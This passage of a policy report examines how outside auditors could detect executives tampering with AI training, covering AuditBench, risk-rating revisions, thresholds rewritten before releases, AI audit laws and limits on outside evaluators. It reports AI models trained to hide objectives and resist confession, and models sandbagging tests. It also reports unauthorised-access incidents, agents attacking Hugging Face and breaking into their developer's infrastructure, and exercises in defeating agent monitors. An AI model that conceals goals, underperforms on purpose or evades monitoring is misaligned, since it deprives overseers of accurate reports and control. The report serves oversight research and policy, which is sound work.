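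None of these studies weakens the warning signs that concern a change's author, timing or source. An auditor can select a file of numbers because a director added it after the final evaluation, without knowing what the numbers do. The file is harder to test once selected, because the director can offer a plausible purpose and the numbers look like any others. If another model generated the file, the auditor would learn more from how the developer trained that model than from reading the file.

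### Examining the trained model

An auditor could also look for harmful behaviour in the finished model. Marks and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a game. One team trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, investigated the model's behaviour, internal workings and training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) says that their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed.

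This is encouraging for auditing training records, but one team's failure could have had other causes. The data may also have been easier to interpret than a careful attacker's would be. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' training methods, based on the work of Marks and colleagues, uses documents that describe the intended behaviour, so anyone who searched such data could find that description.

Investigators without training data have had less success. Taylor and colleagues ran another game in 2025, in which investigators who could only question the models failed to identify the ones deliberately underperforming on tests.

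Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to measure such investigations on a larger scale. It consists of 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. The researchers trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

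| Investigation | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation with the model | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus the best tool, which sends the model many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Easiest group of models, average across tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group of models, average across tools | 22.2% |

Models were easiest to audit when they had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and hardest when they had learned it from demonstrations and had also been through a more effective kind of training against confessing. With the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped the agent with some of the easier models, but on average made it less successful with models that had the more effective training against confessing.

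A better investigator might improve on these figures, since the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models from 2025. But the scoring was generous, because a real auditor who offered ten theories about a model, most of them wrong, would be little help to a company's board. All 56 models also had something to find, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would accuse an honest developer.

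Developers' own audits can also fail. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not detect misalignment as severe as it later found in its four cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests for those behaviours.

One behaviour in AuditBench suggests how training records could help. Models with this behaviour gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Agents limited to conversation rarely discovered it, probably because they had little reason to pose as Anthropic staff. Other agents had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and some of the users it invented claimed to work for Anthropic. These agents then knew what to test, and they succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the invented users reflected the model's training data.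 An auditor with access to that data could have seen such users directly.

Agents can still misread a good clue. Some models became increasingly excited as a conversation went on, and the agents mistook this for flattery, even though one tool gave them summaries that described it plainly.

AuditBench did not give its agents any training data or lists of changes, so its results don't show how much these would have helped. Researchers could find out by giving some investigators a model's change log and others only the model, and by including some models with no planted behaviours. For a realistic test of override, the people who plant the behaviours would need to be free to write false descriptions and approvals for their own changes.

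## What would correspond to reviewing estimates and unusual transactions at an AI developer?

At an AI developer, the nearest thing to an accounting estimate is a judgment the developer makes about its own models, such as that a risk is low or a safeguard is good enough. The nearest thing to a significant unusual transaction is a training run or model version outside the normal release process. Both comparisons are this report's own.

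A safety judgment, like an accounting estimate, leaves executives some discretion. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, internal experts draft each risk report, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy then decide whether the assessment is adequate. An executive in a hurry to release a model could bias that judgment without bypassing any control.

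### Looking back at old judgments

A retrospective review of these judgments could follow five steps, adapted here from the accounting procedure:

1. List each dated judgment in the developer's risk reports and system cards (the documents it publishes with new models), in the original wording.
2. For each one, write down what would show that it was wrong.
3. Record what later tests, incidents and corrections revealed.
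4. Work out what the developer knew at the time, and what it could easily have found out.
5. Ask whether the errors lean towards release.

The original wording matters because developers revise these documents. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", and Anthropic changed this to "very low" to match the main text. Anthropic disclosed the change, but an auditor would still ask for the earlier drafts to see which rating the experts had meant.

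Anthropic's policy already requires each risk report to cover changes to safeguards since the last one, missed goals, and decisions to use certain models internally between reports. It does not require a list of past ratings or a check on whether those ratings tended to be too high or too low.

### Three judgments from February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the current policy. Three of its ratings show how a review might go:

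| Risk | Rating in February | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Models help individuals or small groups make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic found a gap in its safeguards and restated the February risk as low |
| A model sabotages the organisation using it | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic found four incidents of unauthorised access and rated its newer models' risk as low |
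| Models automate research and cause a catastrophe | Very low | Anthropic reworded the threshold twice, and no outcome has settled the question |

The first is the clearest error. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the filters and the logging of suspicious conversations.

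Anthropic said it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February report. It later had a Claude model search the conversations, and staff found no clearly concerning misuse among those they read. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

That search could have missed real misuse during red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Of the 1,197 transcripts the model flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 from red-teaming. If those 30 came from the 378, staff had only an 8% chance of reading any given one, such as a real attempt to get help with a weapon. Yet Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors.

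The sabotage rating is harder to call an error. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had reached almost the same conclusion in October 2025. In March 2026 the outside evaluator METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR said its confidence rested partly on the model's having been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

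Anthropic later disclosed that one of the four incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. Nobody noticed it until August, but the transcript already existed when Anthropic made its February judgment, so the company could have found the incident by then.

None of the four incidents was a catastrophe, however, and smaller failures can occur even when the chance of catastrophe is small. The August rating also covered newer models, so raising it did not imply that February's was wrong. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it raised the rating because the incidents had made the company less certain.

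Anthropic had a test for automated research on which a score below 0.6 would rule out a model matching an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic also asked 16 technical staff whether better tools would likely let the model replace such a researcher within three months, and none thought so. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on this survey because models had reached the top of most of its other tests. An auditor would want to know whether Anthropic had planned to rely on the survey before it saw the score.

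The staff's forecast had a deadline, which makes it easier to check than most safety judgments. But by 7 April Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and little reason to spend three months building tools for the old one, so the forecast may never have been tested.

### Do the errors lean towards release?

A rating that is too low makes it easier to justify a release, and the one clear error here was too low. If honest errors are equally likely to go either way, a single error favours release half the time. Even if the sabotage rating is counted as a second error, the chance of both favouring release is one in four. In the warranty example, it took eight errors in the same direction to bring the chance down to 1 in 256. Three judgments from one document are not enough to establish bias.

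The rating scale may also exaggerate how one-sided the errors are. When a developer starts at "very low", later evidence can raise the rating but can hardly lower it. An auditor could avoid this problem by asking for forecasts that could turn out too high or too low, such as a model's score on an outside test next month.

Developers sometimes err towards caution. Anthropic built strict biology safeguards for Fable 5, then adjusted them to allow more legitimate use. Customers complain when a filter blocks harmless work, so a developer soon hears that it has been too careful, but it may hear nothing when a filter is switched off.

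All of these cases come from Anthropic because it publishes its ratings and corrects them. A review that counted only admitted errors would make a developer that never rechecked its ratings seem more accurate than one that did.

An auditor could also compare the experts' draft with the version that executives approved, without waiting for an outcome. If executives changed eight drafts and lowered the stated risk every time, they would have to explain why. The August sabotage rating is mild evidence against a bias toward lower ratings at Anthropic. Senior people argued on both sides, according to a review by Claude that Anthropic published with the report, and the company chose the higher rating. The comparison would miss any pressure that executives put on the experts before the experts wrote their draft.

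### Why this is harder than checking a warranty estimate

The repair bills for a machine arrive within a year or so, but a developer that calls a catastrophe very unlikely may never get a comparable result to check its estimate against. Suppose it puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year when the true figure is 1 in 20. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is 99.9% under the first figure and 95% under the second, so an uneventful year is almost no evidence about which is right.

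Smaller incidents are more informative, but only if somebody looks for them. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, noted in a published letter that Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes the related criticism that Anthropic argues its monitoring would probably catch serious misbehaviour, but did not notice for months that its models had internet access in tests where they should have had none.

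Later tests are not as reliable as repair bills either, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. A good result could then mean that the model is safe or only that it recognised the test. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Casar's letter quotes Anthropic's account of Mythos 5, which recognised that a certain step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation" when it wasn't.

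Hindsight is a problem in both fields. If researchers find a better way to draw out a model's abilities, an old model may turn out to be more capable than anyone could have shown at the time. An auditor should not count the original underestimate as bias. The contractor platforms are different because Anthropic could have found the gap at the time by sending a forbidden question through one of them.

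### Rules that change shortly before a release

A company cannot change what counts as a broken machine after it has estimated its repair costs, at least not without the auditor noticing. AI developers write their own thresholds and can revise them. Anthropic publishes its revisions with reasons, and several came shortly before a release or a risk assessment:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | What followed |
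|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | Its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they did not add much to the risk | It released its first models with ASL-3 safeguards later that month |
| 2 April 2026 | A new definition of when AI has automated AI research | Readers had found the old wording unclear | It published a risk assessment of Mythos Preview on 7 April |
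| 26 May 2026 | A new threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons | The new wording fits the threat better | It had published the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by 25 June |
| 8 July 2026 | AI research tools do not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration | Its August risk report covered the company's position on 15 July |

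Before the May 2026 change, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" people develop novel weapons. The new threshold covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic said that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to say that its models had crossed the threshold.

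The April change was smaller, but Anthropic described it in two ways. It said on its updates page that neither of that day's edits significantly changed the policy's substance. In the policy's own list of changes, it said the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to reflect what it had meant all along. An auditor would compare the old and new definitions and ignore both descriptions.

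The 2025 change matters for override because executives are insiders, and it narrowed the range of insiders whom the company's security had to withstand. It did not leave executives free to tamper, because ASL-3 security is about the theft of models, not secret training.

Timing by itself is weak evidence. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks, so some were bound to fall just before a release. Not all of them relaxed the rules. An April version let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews of risk reports.

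Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model seems dangerous without crossing it. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening but wants a much stronger justification when a release is pending. An auditor could judge the model under both the old and new wording. If the answer is the same, the change made no difference to that release. Otherwise, the auditor should ask who proposed the change and whether they had already seen the model's results.

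### Ordinary reasons for unusual models

An unusual model often has a good explanation. Anthropic, for example, trains a version of each production model that refuses fewer requests, because it can't measure a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject if the model refuses to discuss it. Anthropic also uses these versions to write training data for its safety filters, but does not generally use them for everyday coding or advice.

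Anthropic made Claude Gov, a version for government customers, by lightly fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4.5 to refuse less often in classified work. The company gave it a shorter set of behavioural tests than a new model gets, because it reasoned that a light fine-tune was unlikely to change much else. It found little or no change in deception or sabotage, but the model had become more willing to help with some kinds of misuse that Anthropic had not meant to allow.

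Anthropic itself reported this result and considered it relevant to misuse by people but not to sabotage by the model. An auditor would still look into it, because a stated purpose explains only the intended changes.

Some unusual models never reach customers. Anthropic does not plan to release one it calls Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and has not been through the full set of pre-release tests. Mowshowitz can think of several good reasons to keep it internal. For example, Anthropic may have specialised it for its own work or may consider it too dangerous to release.

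A model with an ordinary purpose can still cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models in the three incidents it reported in July were deliberately run without cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities. They reached real systems because someone had misconfigured the test environment.

### Asking what a training run was for

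Suppose an auditor finds the following run in a developer's records. An engineer in the chief executive's office fine-tuned a copy of the main model three days after that model's final safety evaluation. The run used 1,200 chip-hours, did not go through the usual review, and was described as "writing assistant for the executive team". The questions below are this report's adaptation of those in paragraph .67 of the PCAOB's AS 2401.

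| Question | Answer | More work? |
|---|---|---|
| Was the run more complicated than its purpose required? | It had two stages. The first taught the executives' writing style, and nobody can explain the second | Yes |
| Did anyone outside the company with ties to its executives take part? | The chief executive's brother owns the firm that supplied 2,000 examples, and nobody had told the auditor | Yes |
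| Could the office have paid for the run without help? | Yes, it cost about $2,400 | No |
| Has the model done what it was supposedly for? | It drafted 300 letters, then wrote 200,000 training examples for the next main model | Yes, first |
| Did its users get terms that others could not? | Staff turned logging off to keep board papers confidential | Yes, though the reason is plausible |
| Did the run help the company meet a target, such as a release date? | No | No |
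| Did managers care more about its label than about what it did? | One asked staff to call it an internal tool, which exempted it from review | Yes |
| Did managers discuss it with the board? | No | Not for this reason alone, since few boards would expect to hear about a writing assistant |

If the model was a writing assistant, that would explain the small budget and perhaps the missing logs, but not why the model wrote training data for its successor. So the auditor should begin with the 200,000 examples, by finding out who asked for them and retraining the next model without them. The auditor should also ask the brother's firm directly what it was told to supply, because the executives' staff could alter the order before handing it over.

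There could still be an innocent explanation. An engineer might have noticed that the assistant wrote unusually clear prose and decided to reuse it. If so, the auditor would expect to find an experiment or a message that predates the examples, and someone who could say what the second stage of training was for.

An auditor who accepts the original purpose of an unusual run should also ask who is using the model now, and for what, because a model or a setting can move on to new uses. Anthropic's filter setting, for example, spread from internal use to the contractor platforms. Paragraph .67 includes no similar question about transactions, because a completed sale usually stays between the buyer and the seller.

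## Who could carry out such an audit if the company's leaders did not want it?

An auditor who asks why somebody trained an unusual model needs a way to make the company answer. Auditors of listed American companies can rely on several laws when they ask about an unusual deal. As of December 2026, AI developers face few equivalent laws, and the outside evaluators who have had internal access to the largest developers got it because the companies agreed.

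### The legal powers behind a financial audit

Under US securities law, a company that sells shares to the public must file accounts that an independent auditor has examined, though it can change auditors. An auditor who can't get enough evidence can refuse to give an opinion, and the SEC does not normally accept accounts without one.

After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It makes a listed company's audit committee, whose members must be independent of management, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. SEC Rule 13b2-2 forbids officers and directors from misleading the auditor about anything material or improperly pressuring the auditor. An executive who lies to the auditor can break this rule even if the auditor isn't fooled.

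Under paragraph .79 of the PCAOB's AS 2401, an auditor who finds evidence of fraud by senior management should report it directly to the audit committee before issuing the audit report. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act also requires an auditor who finds an illegal act with a material effect on the accounts to report to the board if the company fails to deal with it properly. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor has one more business day to send the SEC the report, and can't avoid this by resigning. Auditors may also have to tell their successors about possible fraud, so replacing the auditor doesn't necessarily hide the problem.

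The PCAOB inspects auditors, although some critics doubt that it has been strict lately. Auditors' powers also work only if they use them. Ernst & Young could speak to Lehman's audit committee whenever it wanted, but it did not tell the committee about Matthew Lee's allegation.

This table compares those powers with the AI laws described below. The comparison is this report's own.

| Power behind a US financial audit | Closest equivalent for an AI developer |
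|---|---|
| A listed company must have an outside audit | Illinois will require large developers to have one from 2028 |
| Independent directors hire the auditor | None; Illinois leaves the choice to the developer |
| Officers may not mislead the auditor | California forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty falls on the company |
| The auditor takes suspected fraud by senior managers to the audit committee, and sometimes to the SEC | None for auditors, although some employees can safely report dangers to the authorities |
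| A regulator inspects the auditors | None |

### What the AI laws require

| Law | Outside audit | Access to training records | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | No | No | Yes, for staff who deal with serious safety risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | No | No | Mainly through the state's general labour law |
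| Illinois' SB 315, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Whatever the auditor reasonably needs to check compliance | Yes, for staff who deal with serious safety risks |
| EU AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | No regular audit, but the Commission can evaluate a model | The Commission can demand documents and information | Yes, under the EU's whistleblower directive |
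| EU code of practice, which developers may choose to sign | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Mostly no, since the evaluators test the model | Signatories promise not to retaliate |

California and New York rely on disclosure. According to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*, large developers in California must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any third-party evaluations, but they don't have to commission any. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) recounts that New York initially passed a measure similar to Illinois' audit requirement. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent in either state's current law.

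The European Commission has the broadest power to look at training records. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Commission uses these powers when it sees a reason to investigate, whereas a financial auditor returns every year without needing one. The Act doesn't mention tampering by executives, so somebody would first have to suspect it.

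### The Illinois audits

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says it is the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* credits three states with preparing the ground for such audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the change is from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work.

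The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and an auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the framework and related duties. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

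These rules leave several gaps for an auditor looking for override. The auditor is entitled only to materials reasonably necessary for checking compliance, so if a developer's framework hardly mentions training records, its executives could argue that the auditor doesn't need to see many. The framework must address how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification" by insiders, but a chief executive can claim to have authorised a change. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have been given the power to apply them, but an executive may be able to bypass those controls.

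The report goes to the developer, and even the state's attorney general is entitled only to a version redacted for matters such as trade secrets and security. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

The Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, those standards treat override as a risk in every audit, so an auditor could cite them as a reason to test for it. However, they were written for accounts, and a developer would probably object.

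### Bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page proposal from June, would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In July its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and other House members introduced part of it separately as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). That bill would set national standards for independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

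OpenAI has endorsed the plan for independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But by 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had passed committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

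Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The point about records is especially strong for management override, because an auditor who arrives after a scandal can read only what the company kept. A developer that never lodged hashes of its training records can't prove later that nobody changed them.

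### How much deception an audit allows for

The most detailed proposal for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research institute AVERI. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much they take on trust. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Could it catch executives who deceive the auditor? | Estimated cost |
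|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The model, through an interface that accepts questions, plus a few internal documents, usually over several weeks | No. The auditor largely accepts what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training logs, some training data, records of how the company used its chips, and interviews with staff, over several months | No. The auditor assumes the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
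| AAL-3 | All models, the training data and detailed logs, with authority to examine anything, over several years | Mostly, but not if executives have compromised the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and inspections at short notice | Yes, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

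Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Neither level is designed to catch deception. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon.

Accountants, by contrast, don't limit tests for management override to the most expensive audits. AI auditors could likewise run these tests at AAL-2. They would already have training logs, data and chip records, so they could select some suspicious training changes and examine the evidence behind them. They would have to choose the samples themselves, because a company with something to hide would choose harmless ones. They could still miss an unrecorded run, but they would be harder to deceive than auditors who assumed the company was honest.

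Brundage and colleagues also say that if a company's executives withhold information without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. They borrow this from financial auditing, where the auditor would qualify the opinion or decline to give one. A listed company can't easily carry on after either outcome, but an AI developer can keep selling its models after a bad report unless customers or insurers object or the law prevents it.

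### What outside evaluators have been allowed to see

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents operate without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop.

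The companies could not veto the report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company, including one whose executives were hiding something, could have withdrawn without the public knowing before it approved the release of its private information. The companies could also redact that information from the report. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and it sometimes omitted unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions.

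Anthropic has shown METR more than it has published. It gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 to review (METR, 2026). When METR examined the section on automated research in the February risk report, it saw five passages left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) nevertheless said publicly in May that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

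Two other engagements came closer to a hostile test. In March a METR employee finished three weeks of trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and in October METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. An executive who wanted to misuse AI agents would have to get past these systems, so having outsiders test them helps.

The limits on outside investigators were clearer after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact private information from the report and set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. It had planned a two-day visit but invited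 the researchers back twice when they raised questions or pointed out gaps in the data. They ended up with about 1,300 full transcripts.

Commenters on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out that the researchers had no access to the main model involved. OpenAI said it had closed the model off from its own researchers too. One commenter argued against calling the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite the researchers back. This describes the terms fairly, but the researchers disclosed those terms themselves and stood by their findings.

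METR wants deeper access in future. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, interview staff, and trace bad behaviour to the training runs that reinforced it. Such tracing would resemble the tests of training changes described earlier. None of METR's published accounts describes a developer handing over a full list of its training changes and letting METR choose which to examine.

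### Paying the auditor

Perhaps the most familiar objection to private audits is that the audited company pays for them. Illinois forbids developers from making the auditor's fee depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's work still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues think this rule is not enough. They call for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

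Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and rules reduce it by limiting how much they depend on a single client. Brundage and colleagues mention limits of 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. If every client paid an AI audit firm the same amount, the firm would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. The firm could take on other kinds of work, but not consulting for the companies it audits.

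METR avoids the problem of fees by relying on donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. It still accepts free use of the companies' models, which it valued at about $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation alone. It also acknowledges that it needs good relationships with developers, and that this affected its judgements about drafting and redaction. Even an auditor funded by donations needs the company's permission to see its training records, unless the law requires the company to give access.

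A state could remove both forms of dependence by choosing the auditor and charging the developers for the audit. Illinois already plans to divide the cost of administering its law among large developers. The state could pay auditors from a similar levy, though its current law doesn't provide for this.

### Protecting secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about showing outsiders their training records. A rival could learn much from the data and settings, and a thief who obtained the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen. An auditor who works for several developers would also be an attractive target. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

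Auditors can reduce the risk of leaks by working at the company's offices, on computers it controls, under agreements that penalize disclosure. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, with information at the strictest levels available only to the researchers directly involved. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under similar restrictions.

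These precautions can hinder an audit for override. Illinois lets developers forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove materials. If the auditor reads a data list in March and can't take anything away, nobody outside the company can prove in June that someone has changed it. Keeping a hash of the list would solve this, so a law that protects secrets could explicitly exempt hashes.

### Finding enough auditors

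Few people understand frontier training well enough to audit it, and many of them own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the audited company, while other team members could own shares if they disclose them. Specialists could also work as subcontractors. An accountant who knows how to select suspicious entries might lead the work with an engineer who can rerun the training, so no one needs both skills.

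AI can do some of the reading. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, though it said they were often unreliable. Commenters on LessWrong noted that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models that had taken part in the incident. An audit for management override would need to use another company's models.

### When a founder controls the board

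If an auditor at a listed company found planted training data and evidence implicating the chief executive, the auditor would report it to the audit committee. But a founder with most of the votes can replace the committee's members at the next election of directors, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta.

A board may also struggle to act against a chief executive who has no such control. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. That dispute was not about tampering with training, but a board that investigated its chief executive for tampering could face the same pressure, especially if the evidence was technical and most employees had not seen it.

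The auditor therefore needs someone outside the company to report to. Section 10A gives financial auditors a way to report to the SEC. Brundage and colleagues propose that at AAL-3 an oversight body should receive the full report and be able to inspect the audit. They also want a body modelled on the PCAOB to set standards and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. A law could combine these ideas by requiring an AI auditor who suspects senior management to tell the regulator directly.

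Employees may know about tampering long before an auditor does, and Illinois will give some of them a way to report it without alerting an accused executive. Developers must let covered employees report concerns anonymously and must share each quarter's reports with all officers and directors except those accused in them. Employees can also go to the attorney general. However, the law's own protections apply only to staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in the chief executive's office who is ordered to fine-tune a model might not qualify, and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

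Going to a regulator would help less if the government was behind the tampering. AAL-4 partly addresses this problem because it uses several audit teams, which are chosen independently of one another and may come from more than one country.
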